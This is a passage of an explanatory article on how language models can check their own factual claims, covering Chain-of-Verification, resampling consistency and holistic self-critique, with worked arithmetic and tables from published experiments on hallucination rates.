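# How a language model can check its own factual claims: isolated verification questions and agreement across samples

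## What it means for a model to check itself without sources

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that includes some false statements. A false or invented statement that a model presents as true is called a hallucinated claim. People usually catch these claims by looking them up in a search engine or a reference work. A model can also test its own claims without outside material, using only what it learned in training.

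*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. When asked to name some politicians born in New York, ChatGPT began its list with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston, so two of the first three names are wrong.

There are at least three ways to have the model check this list, which is its draft. One is holistic self-critique, in which the model is shown the draft and asked to review and improve the whole thing. Another is to ask a verification question, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", in isolation, meaning without showing the model the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues built their method, Chain-of-Verification, around such questions, and here the model answered Chicago, which contradicts the draft. The third is resampling, which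 means asking the original query a few more times and comparing the lists. A name that appears in every list is better supported than one that appears only once.

All three use the same model and the same stored knowledge. They differ in the text the model has in its context while it checks.

### Why the same query can give different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context consists of the user's query, any earlier exchange, and what it has written of its answer so far. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token it could write next. The program picks one, appends it to the context and runs the computation again. This loop never changes an earlier token. Once "Hillary Clinton" is in the list, the name is part of the input for every later word, including any review the model writes of its own answer.

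Suppose a model has just written "Hillary Clinton was born in" and gives Chicago a probability of 60%, New York 30% and Boston 10% (the numbers are invented). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it writes Chicago every time. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so about three in ten answers are New York.

Temperature sets how random the draw is. The model computes a raw score z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as above. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results, so Chicago rises to 78%, New York falls to 20% and Boston falls to 2%. As T approaches zero, the draw becomes greedy decoding, which people call "temperature 0".

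Resampling therefore needs a temperature above zero, since greedy decoding would in principle reproduce the first list. The resampled answers will agree if the model gives Chicago nearly all of the probability, and vary if it spreads the probability thinly over a dozen cities. Sampling consistency, the degree to which resampled answers agree with a claim or with one another, roughly indicates those probabilities even when the user has no access to them.

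### What a self-check can draw on

Whatever a model has learned about birthplaces is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. A self-check adds no evidence to them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised the natural objection, asking why a model that can correct itself does not give the correct answer in the first place.

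Part of the answer is that a model can make a wrong claim for two reasons. It may lack the fact, either because the fact was missing from its training data or because the model didn't learn it. Or it may have the fact stored in its weights but fail to recall it in a particular context. The Clinton error looks like the second kind, since the model produced Chicago when asked directly but not when asked for a list.

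Asking a model again can correct an error only if the model has learned the fact. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in three small open models. An instruction to be factual corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts the models had learned, but at most about 3% of the errors on facts they hadn't. Self-checking can still help when a model never learned a fact, such as a person's birthplace, because differing answers to the same question can reveal that it is guessing. A user can then flag the claim or drop it.

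Models seem to store many facts that they cannot recall directly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as known only if the model usually got it right on each of four questions. Two of the four ran in reverse, for example from the band Oasis to the Boardwalk club instead of from the club to the band. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out their reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they stored but did not directly know.

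The gap is partly an effect of the tests. A fact counts as "stored" if the model succeeds once in a helpful context, but as "known" only if it succeeds on all four questions. Developers also probably favour Wikipedia in training, so obscure facts from elsewhere may well be missing more often. But neither point easily explains why reasoning, with the same weights and no new evidence, let the models produce facts that they had failed to produce directly.

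### How researchers score a check

For example, a draft might contain ten claims, four of them false. A checker ranks the claims from most to least suspect and flags the top five. The false claims rank 1st, 3rd, 4th and 8th. The usual measures are then as follows.

| Measure | What it gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The share of flagged claims that are false | 3 of 5, or 60% |
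| Recall | The share of false claims that the checker flags | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| AUROC | The chance that a random false claim ranks as more suspect than a random true one | 18 of 24 false–true pairs in the right order, or 0.75 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision averaged over the points where each further false claim comes to light | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/8) / 4, or about 0.73 |

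Precision and recall depend on how many claims the checker flags. The two area measures depend only on how it ranks the claims, so they are useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a cut-off. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 for any draft, but its area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the share of false claims, which is 0.4 here. A precision-recall area of 0.73 is therefore respectable for this draft but would be poor for one in which 70% of the claims are false.

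Researchers also apply precision and recall to the answers themselves. One of the first three names on the New York list is right, so the precision of those three is 33%.

Longer texts need a finer measure because a single sentence often mixes true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found such mixtures in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Their measure splits a text into short statements that each carry one piece of information, then calculates the percentage that a chosen reference supports. If Wikipedia supports 20 of the 30 statements in a biography, the biography scores 66.7%. A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding queries it declined.

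Human annotators gave ChatGPT a FActScore of 58.3% on biographies of 183 people, with far worse results for obscure people than for well-known ones. FActScore measures precision but not recall, which matters for any method that deletes claims, because a model can raise its score by writing less or declining to answer. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies. The score also weights every statement equally, whether it gives a birthplace or a cause of death.

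### The record of holistic self-critique

The simplest self-check is to ask a model to review its own work. Huang and colleagues ran an early and influential test of this method. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote down any problems, then answered again with that feedback in its context. It then repeated the review in a second round. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning) and HotpotQA (100 questions that take several steps, answered here from memory). Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on every question but, to save money, gave GPT-4 a random 200 from each of the two larger sets.

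Accuracy in per cent:

| Model and test | Draft | After one review | After two reviews | Review with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

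In the last column, the experimenters used the correct answers to stop the review as soon as the model was right. Some earlier papers had done this too, which accounts for their gains. The models could repair some of their errors, but they could not identify which answers needed repair. Without the correct answers to stop the review, they spoiled more good answers than they fixed bad ones. The most extreme case was the collapse of GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant and a request to find problems seems to push the model towards one of them. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. Accuracy fell with every wording, though the size of the loss varied a good deal.

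When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another's answers to GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

However, these experiments mostly test arithmetic and common sense, which are different tasks from recalling facts. Only HotpotQA comes close to testing recall. With only 100 questions used, the drop from 26% to 25% is a difference of one question, and Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their analysis of changed answers because the sample was so small. They also limit their own conclusion to reasoning.

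A year later, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that models improve their answers in general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback. Many reported successes had used an answer key or started from a weak prompt. Huang and colleagues had already identified one such weak prompt, in a task of writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. In their rerun, having the model review its text raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the initial prompt told the model to include every concept, coverage was 81.8% before review and 75.1% after.

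Kamoi and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is feedback, because models revise well enough when they are reliably told what is wrong. They say self-correction works with dependable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after fine-tuning (further training) on large amounts of feedback data. It can also work with prompting alone if an answer is very easy to verify, or if it can be split into parts that are each easier to check than the whole was to write. Their example of the second case is a list of politicians born in New York. So although the survey is sceptical of self-correction, it allows that asking a separate question about each name could work.

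### Whether the result still holds

Those experiments used older models. Many current ones are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate reasoning, often including some self-correction, before they answer. The general claim that review makes answers worse no longer holds. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games, and found that review raised scores on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. The gains were largest on SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, where review removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Solutions to such formulas are hard to find but easy to check, so this result is roughly what we would expect from the exceptions Kamoi and colleagues identified.

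Harm to correct answers has not gone away, though. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran 29 open-weight models and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes/no reading comprehension), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. He used different procedures for different models, which makes these counts a rough tally. His arithmetic is more durable:

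change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × repair rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

If a review corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains a net 14 points. A model that starts at 95% gains 1.5 points from corrections but loses 1.9, so it ends up slightly less accurate. As a model's initial accuracy rises, a lower rate of spoiled answers is enough to cancel the benefit of the corrections.

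This may also explain some of the findings on reasoning models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains from adding self-correction to DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model, and suggests that such models already correct themselves as they reason. The evidence for that is mixed at best. *FoE* (2026) tracks how errors multiply within a model's reasoning and finds that self-reflection removes only a very small share of them. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis asked eight frontier models to write valid scientific test items, critique them and then revise them. The gains were modest, and models marketed for their reasoning had no advantage. A model that starts with high accuracy has little to gain from a review, even if its built-in checking is weak. Training can improve reflection, as it did in *Teaching Large Reasoning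 Models Effective Reflection* (2026), but that study needed known correct answers to select its training examples.

A model can check a proposed solution to a logical formula by working through it, but it can check "Hillary Clinton, born in New York" only against the fact it has stored, and the draft is in its context while it tries to recall that fact. Of the tasks Stav and colleagues tested, the closest to checking a factual draft is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that require knowledge as well as reasoning. Critique and revision by Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all answers and turned 9.3% from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, which was not a statistically significant change. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, so the case against reviewing a whole factual draft this way still rests partly on analogy.

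## Chain-of-Verification: answering questions about a draft without seeing it

Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta AI and ETH Zurich developed Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks its draft by turning it into small factual questions and answering them. The model sees the draft while it writes the questions and again when it uses the answers to revise, but it answers the questions in a context that does not contain the draft. In one version of the method, the draft stays in the context during answering too.

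### The four steps

One model performs all four steps, without search or any other tool. Only the prompt changes.

The model first drafts an answer as usual. Next, with the query and the draft in its context, it plans verification questions. For example, if the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, a suitable question is when the war started and ended. The model generates the wording itself, which need not follow the draft's phrasing. It then answers the questions. Finally, given both the draft and the answers, it writes a revised version.

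For the query about New York politicians, the revised list drops Clinton and Bloomberg and keeps Trump, whose birthplace the model gave as Queens, New York City.

The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model that Meta released in early 2023. Meta had not trained it to follow instructions, so Dhuliawala and colleagues used few-shot prompts, which show the model a few worked examples and leave it to continue the pattern. The prompt for planning questions about a biography contained three passages about other people, each followed by its facts and a question for each fact, and then the new passage. The model processed biographies in pieces, such as single sentences, because longer pieces would have made the prompt too long.

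The revision prompt contains the original passage, then the words "From another source", then the verification questions with their answers. The model learns from the examples in the prompt to keep what the two sources agree on. The other source is actually the same model, which answered the questions a moment earlier. Presumably the label helps the model treat the answers as evidence as strong as the passage, though nobody seems to have tested the revision without it.

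### What the context contains

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four variants, which differ mainly in the third step.

In the joint variant, the model writes each question and answers it immediately, in one prompt that also contains the draft, so no answer is isolated from the draft or from the earlier questions and answers. Unlike in holistic self-critique, the model still has to ask specific questions. This makes the variant a useful control, because any gain of the other variants over it can't come from the questions alone.

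The two-step variant uses one prompt to plan the verification questions and another to answer them. The second prompt contains all the questions but not the draft. The model answers the questions one after another, so each answer becomes part of the context for the next.

Factored verification puts each question in its own prompt, which contains neither the draft nor the other answers. A short program splits the list of questions into these prompts, which can run in parallel.

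Factor+revise answers the questions in the same way and then adds a cross-check. For each question, a separate prompt gives the model the claim from the draft, the question and the answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. If the claim is partially consistent, the model also writes out the consistent part.

| Variant | Planning | Answering | Cross-check | Revision |
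|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Query and draft | Query, draft, and all earlier questions and answers | None | Draft, questions and answers |
| Two-step | Query and draft | All the questions, and the answers so far | None | Draft, questions and answers |
| Factored | Query and draft | One question | None | Draft, questions and answers |
| Factor+revise | Query and draft | One question | One claim from the draft, its question and its answer | Draft, questions, answers and labels |

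Every prompt also contains the worked examples, which concern other queries.

The word "factored" comes from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They instead wanted a model's written reasoning to reflect how it really reaches its answer. In their factored decomposition, the model breaks a hard question into subquestions and answers each in a fresh context, inserting earlier answers into any subquestions that depend on them. It then answers the original question from the collected results.

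Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested factored decomposition, in which the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. When the input contained a misleading feature, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with factored decomposition, 11.3 points with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 16.0 points when the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context. The protection therefore came from separating the contexts, since breaking up the question gave none by itself. On questions without misleading features, however, factored decomposition scored 81.8%, while the single-context version scored 85.6%. The researchers attribute this difference to the extra information the model has in a single context when it answers each subquestion.

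In factored verification, the model answers each question without seeing the draft or the other questions and answers. This keeps possible errors in either from influencing the answer, but hiding the other questions and answers may also remove helpful information.

### Results on Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues used four tests. The first had 56 list queries about people of a given profession born in a given city, such as politicians born in Boston, with Wikidata (a public database of facts) as the answer key. The second had 55 harder list queries made from Wikipedia category names, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam. The third had 418 questions from the MultiSpanQA dataset, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. Each question had several short answers, which the model had to give from memory. The fourth was the biography task of Min and colleagues, scored with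 an automatic version of FActScore. Dhuliawala and colleagues do not state how many biographies they used.

| Llama 65B | Wikidata lists, precision | Category lists, precision | MultiSpanQA, F1 | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not run | not run |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
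| Factor+revise | not run | not run | not run | 71.4 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.

Every variant improved on the draft in every test where it was run, and factored verification beat the joint variant on all four tests. This is decent evidence that having the draft in context during answering hurts the results. There is much less evidence that each question needs its own context. Only the two list tests compare two-step with factored verification. Two-step scored higher on the Wikidata lists and came within a point of factored on the category lists.

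The list tests are also very small. The Wikidata drafts contained about 3.5 names per query, and the revised lists about one. Over all 56 queries, the two-step variant left roughly 38 false names and the factored variant 44, with about 21 true names each, so the two-step variant leads by only about six names. The joint variant left about 23 true names and 55 false ones, which is still only a dozen or so more false names than the other variants left. The tests used greedy decoding with one run per query, so they don't measure how much the scores might vary with, for example, different worked examples.

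The paper's figures for the category lists are also inconsistent. It reports a precision of 0.21 for the two-step version, but its averages of 0.50 true and 0.52 false names per list give a precision of 0.49. The factored figures do not quite match either. One of the numbers must be wrong in each case, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from small differences in the precision column.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested a general request for more thinking by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama 2 70B Chat, a newer model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. On the Wikidata lists, the model's precision fell from 0.12 to 0.08 as the average number of false names per list rose from 3.9 to 8.9. On biographies, the instruction made almost no difference (41.3 without it, 41.1 with it). These comparisons are imperfect because the chat model had no worked examples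 to show it how long an answer should be, but they suggest that the gains of Chain-of-Verification do not come simply from writing more text before the final answer.

### Where the biography gain comes from

People tend to quote the biography result, a rise from 55.9 to 71.4. Most of that rise comes from something other than hiding the draft.

| Change | Gain in FActScore |
|---|---|
| Add verification questions, with the draft in the context (draft to joint) | 4.9 |
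| Answer each question in isolation (joint to factored) | 2.9 |
| Add the explicit cross-check (factored to factor+revise) | 7.7 |
| Total | 15.5 |

The largest single improvement, about half of the gain, came from the cross-check, which puts the claim from the draft back in the model's context. Isolation accounts for less than a fifth of the gain.

Isolation can still matter. The cross-check compares the claim with an answer that the model produced without seeing the draft, and it would find no errors if that answer merely repeated the claim. Nobody ran the cross-check on joint answers, so we can't tell how much of the 7.7 points depends on isolation. The table also adds the parts in only one order, and another order might have given them different shares.

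The cross-check may help so much because it handles each comparison separately. In plain factored verification, a single prompt has to compare all the answers with the passage and rewrite it at the same time. Factor+revise makes one comparison per prompt and writes down the result, which Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest makes it easier for the model to reason about inconsistencies. The "partially consistent" label may also help by letting the model keep the true part of a mixed claim.

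### Whether the method only deletes

The revised biographies were shorter than the drafts, averaging 12.3 facts against 16.6, so some of the gain in FActScore could come from deletion alone. Multiplying the number of facts by the score gives an approximate count of true facts, and the rest are counted as false. The count is approximate because FActScore averages the percentages of separate biographies instead of pooling all their facts. For the Wikidata lists, the paper gives the counts directly.

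| | True per answer | False per answer | True, as a share of the draft's | False, as a share of the draft's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | | |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 69% | 33% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 64% | 23% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 64% | 27% |
| Biographies, draft | 9.3 | 7.3 | | |
| Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 | 84% | 69% |
| Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 | 80% | 58% |
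| Factor+revise | 8.8 | 3.5 | 95% | 48% |

On the lists, the method removes about three quarters of the false names, but also more than a third of the true ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss of true names relatively small. That is fair compared with the number of false names removed, but the loss might matter to a user who wants a long list of Boston politicians.

Factor+revise does far better on biographies. The average biography loses about half a true fact and nearly four false ones. It leaves more true facts and fewer false ones than plain factored verification does, so the cross-check can't just be a stricter filter.

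Shortening a text at random would leave its precision about the same. Dhuliawala and colleagues ran a similar test by cutting Llama 2 70B Chat's long biographies to ten sentences, which raised the score only from 41.3 to 42.7. The larger gain from verification must therefore come from finding the false facts. The average loss of 0.5 true and 3.8 false facts doesn't show whether verification only deleted facts or also corrected some.

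On MultiSpanQA, Chain-of-Verification added correct answers that the drafts lacked. Recall, the share of expected answers that the model gives, rose from 0.38 in the drafts to 0.42 with the joint variant and 0.46 with the factored one, and deleting answers cannot raise recall. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 with both variants, so the advantage of isolating the questions on this test was entirely in recall. The gain in recall makes sense for this kind of question. If the draft gives the wrong year for the printing press, the verification answer can replace it. When the task is to list politicians born in New York, learning that Clinton was born in Chicago gives the model a reason to remove her but doesn't supply another name.

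With factor+revise, Llama 65B scored higher on precision than ChatGPT (58.7) and PerplexityAI (61.6), which could search the web. But by the same rough arithmetic, an average ChatGPT biography contained about 20 true facts and 14 false ones, while a verified Llama biography contained about 9 true and 3.5 false. Which is better depends on whether the reader minds errors more than missing facts. PerplexityAI stayed ahead on the rarest facts, where a model has little information in its weights to check against.

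### From 17% to 32%

On the Wikidata lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were right. When they asked a verification question about each name separately, the model answered about 70% correctly. This comparison has become the usual argument for the method.

The two percentages measure performance on different tasks. Listing politicians born in Boston requires finding people who fit a description, while saying where a given politician was born only requires recalling one fact about a named person. A person could easily be better at the second task too. Still, the comparison shows that the model had the knowledge to catch many of the false names. In the ChatGPT example, rewording the list query wasn't enough to bring out that knowledge, and the new list still included Clinton and Bloomberg.

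To estimate what a check of this quality can achieve, suppose a model applies it to 100 names, of which 17 are correct and 83 are wrong. Suppose also that the check is right 70% of the time for both groups, and that the model keeps every name that passes.

- Of the 17 true names, about 12 pass.
- Of the 83 false names, about 58 fail and 25 pass.
- The final list has 37 names, of which 12 are true, or about 32%.

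The observed precision of factored verification was 0.32.

The assumption of equal accuracy may not hold, so this result is weaker confirmation than it looks. An open question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose the query asks for politicians born in Boston and the list includes someone born in Denver. If the model wrongly answers Phoenix when asked for that person's birthplace, it still removes the name. It keeps the name only if it answers Boston. A model that gets 70% of birthplaces right should therefore let through far fewer than 30% of the false names, unless its mistakes tend to favour the city in the query.

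Yet 27% of the false names and 64% of the true names survived, close to the 30% and 70% in the calculation. So something else must have kept false names on the list. The model's wrong answers may have tended to name the city in question. The model also has the draft in its context when it revises, and may have kept some names despite the answers. Wikidata may also lack some people's birthplaces, in which case true names that were rightly kept would count as false. The published figures don't show which of these mattered, and the agreement at 32% may be partly luck.

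The arithmetic still shows how much the result depends on the draft. If the draft was very inaccurate, a check that is right seven times in ten leaves a list that is only one third true. If the draft was 56% true, like the average Llama biography, the same check would leave a list that is about 75% true.

### How the draft gets in through the questions

When the model answers a verification question in isolation, its prompt doesn't include the draft. But the model wrote that question while looking at the draft, so anything the question repeats from the draft is back in the prompt.

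The wording of a yes/no question can lead a model to agree with a false claim even when it gives the right fact in answer to an open question. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, was born, and it correctly answered 29 July 1957. When they asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. It also correctly gave Washington, D.C. as the birthplace of John F. Kennedy Jr., but when they asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes and then contradicted itself within two sentences by naming the hospital in Washington where he was born.

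They then compared three kinds of question on the category lists. The rule-based questions used a fixed template to ask whether a given name answers the query. The model wrote the other two kinds, which were yes/no questions and open questions.

| Questions | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based yes/no | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

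Open questions beat yes/no questions when the model answered them in isolation, but the two did equally well when the draft was in the context. We would expect this if yes/no questions do harm by bringing the disputed claim into the context, since in the joint variant the claim is already there. However, the gap between 0.19 and 0.22 is small, and on 55 short lists it probably amounts to a few names. The ChatGPT cases are anecdotes that agree with the table, but neither is a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

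An open question can also contain a false premise. Suppose a draft wrongly credits a physicist with the 1998 Nobel Prize. The question "For what work did she win the 1998 Nobel Prize?" assumes the claim is true, so a model that accepts the premise will describe some plausible work and appear to confirm the draft. Asking "Which prizes has she won?" would test the claim. Radhakrishnan and colleagues likewise say that the separate contexts in their method reduce the influence of a misleading feature only if the subquestions don't contain that feature.

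A verification question can also leave out too much. "When was he born?" contains no false claim, but it can't be answered on its own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense in a separate context, and they added worked examples to discourage this. A good verification question fully names its subject and omits the detail being checked, as in "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

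Even a well-formed verification question may concern a different event from the claim it is meant to check. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the cross-check with a draft that mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and they expect the cross-check to find an inconsistency. Both dates are correct, since Texas declared its independence from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later. A check that worked as intended here would therefore reject a true statement. Such mismatches may explain some of the true facts that verified answers lose.

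A claim that no question covers goes unchecked. During planning, the model selects which statements to test with the draft in its context. If it produces no question about a date in a subordinate clause, the date passes into the revision unchecked. Dhuliawala and colleagues do not report what share of the claims in their drafts received a question. They compare the model's questions with templates, but a template for list entries covers every entry by design. Coverage is harder in prose, where one sentence may contain a birthplace, a profession and two dates. Their tests were also limited to directly stated facts, and they note that errors in reasoning or opinions would need separate study.

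### Tests on newer models

These results date from 2023 and come from a model that was modest even then. No published test seems adequate to show whether they hold for models from 2025 and 2026. Such a test would need long factual drafts, the same questions answered both jointly and in isolation, and a count of true facts as well as false ones. Each existing study lacks at least one of these.

The closest is *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a system that looks up facts while it writes and compares it with several other methods, including factor+revise without any lookup. The models were Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, both from 2024. The prompts included 250 about particular objects and concepts (LongFact), 141 mixed requests for information (FAVA), 241 fact-seeking requests from real users (AlpacaFact) and 181 requests for biographies.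 Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible.

They scored the answers with VeriScore, which extracts verifiable claims and checks them against Google search results. Unlike FActScore, it combines precision with a kind of recall. An answer reaches full recall only if it has at least as many supported claims as the typical number of claims for that set of prompts, for example 43 for a biography.

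| VeriScore F1 | 70B, draft | 70B, factor+revise | 8B, draft | 8B, factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| FAVA | 52.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 51.3 |
| Biographies | 37.1 | 37.7 | 28.9 | 25.1 |

Verification changed the larger model's scores only slightly, lowering them more often than raising them, and clearly hurt the smaller model's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to length, because the verified answers were often shorter and their high precision did not make up for the lost recall. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the larger model's verified answers to its unverified ones in only 31–39% of comparisons.

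Much of the difference between this result and the large gain on Llama 65B could come from the measure. An average Llama 65B draft contains an estimated 9.3 true facts, compared with 8.8 after factor+revise. If these are scored in the same style, with full recall set at 43 true facts, precision rises from 56% to 71%, recall falls from 22% to 20%, and F1 rises only from about 31 to about 32. That gain is about the same size as the change on biographies for Llama 3.1 70B. The calculation is crude, because FActScore and VeriScore divide a text into claims differently and a threshold of 43 is severe for such short biographies. A lower threshold would restore the large gain. Still, the calculation shows that both studies' results could be correct, with the method making answers more accurate but somewhat less detailed.

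That can't explain why the 8B model's LongFact score fell by 19 points. A small model may write poor questions or lose good material when it rewrites the draft. Chen and colleagues also used an adapted version of someone else's implementation, and because they included the method only for comparison, they had less reason to tune it than its inventors did. They did not run the joint or two-step variants, so their results don't measure the effect of isolation itself. When they let the verification step read retrieved passages, the 70B model scored above its draft on all four sets, but it scored higher still when it had such passages before writing.

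*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* tests Chain-of-Verification and other methods on newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over the models, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy by 2.3 points on HotpotQA and 18.9 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and lowered it by 1.4 on CommonSenseQA. The GPQA gain is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy started at 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options. Some of the gain may come from better-formed answers. Self-Refine, in which a model critiques its answer as a whole, raised accuracy more on both GPQA (22.1 points) and HotpotQA (4.7 points).

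The benchmark is weak evidence about isolated checking. It uses short questions, mathematics and code, with about 100 items from each set, and contains no long factual drafts. Its HotpotQA questions probably did not test memory, since GPT-3.5 started at 83%, compared with 26% when Huang and colleagues had it answer without supporting text. Most importantly, the benchmark reports an average of one model call per answer for Chain-of-Verification, but isolated answering needs separate calls for the draft, the plan, the answers and the revision. If that figure is right, the model did everything in a single context, and the experiment tested something like the joint variant.

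One set of results still helps show when verification is worthwhile. With Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 52.1% of the wrong HotpotQA answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong, a far better ratio than holistic review achieved in the early experiments. But Claude's own accuracy on HotpotQA was already 88.3%. If the same rates applied to its own answers, it would gain 6.1 points from corrections and lose 5.9 from new errors, leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, where its accuracy started at 32.3%, the corresponding rates of 31.6% and 8.1% would give a net gain of nearly 19 points.

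More recent work has moved towards training models to verify themselves instead of prompting them to. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model on examples that answer a question, pose and answer a verification question, answer the original question again and judge whether the results agree. The experiments use short factual questions, so they don't show how isolated checks perform on long drafts either.

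## Why a check that cannot see the draft can catch more

Llama 65B's verification answers led to better revisions when the model answered without the draft in its context, but the experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues don't show why. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

A model that can see its draft while checking it may copy the draft's errors. Language models learn to continue text, so whatever is already in the context, right or wrong, becomes more likely to reappear. If copying is the cause, a wrong draft should make the check less accurate no matter who wrote it.

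The model may also stick to a claim it has already made. After "Hillary Clinton was born in New York", a sentence that supports the claim is a more natural continuation than one that retracts it. If this tendency affects the model's answers, the model should reject some of its own claims when asked about them separately, and it should make fewer errors when it reasons before stating an answer.

A model may be less critical of text that is presented as its own. It would then correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error uncorrected in its own answer.

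Alternatively, the verification question may be easier to answer than the original query, as one person's birthplace is easier to recall than a whole list. In that case, a narrow question should help even when the model can see the draft, and hiding the draft should add no further benefit.

| Explanation | Does reviewing the draft in a new session remove the cause? | Does answering without the draft remove it? |
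|---|---|---|
| Copying from the context | No | Yes |
| Commitment to an earlier claim | Mostly | Yes |
| Leniency towards its own text | Yes, unless the model recognises its own writing | Yes |
| Narrow questions are easier | No | No |

Hiding the draft therefore removes copying, commitment and leniency together, provided that the question doesn't repeat the claim. An isolated question is also narrower than a request to review the whole draft, and these four differences make many comparisons between the two hard to interpret. The joint variant of Chain-of-Verification, which asks narrow questions but keeps the draft in view, beat the unverified draft. It did not beat the factored variant, which hides the draft, so narrow questions probably explain only part of the improvement.

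### Claims that a model rejects when asked separately

The best-known evidence for commitment comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime. Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the right answer was always no. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The right answer was again always no.

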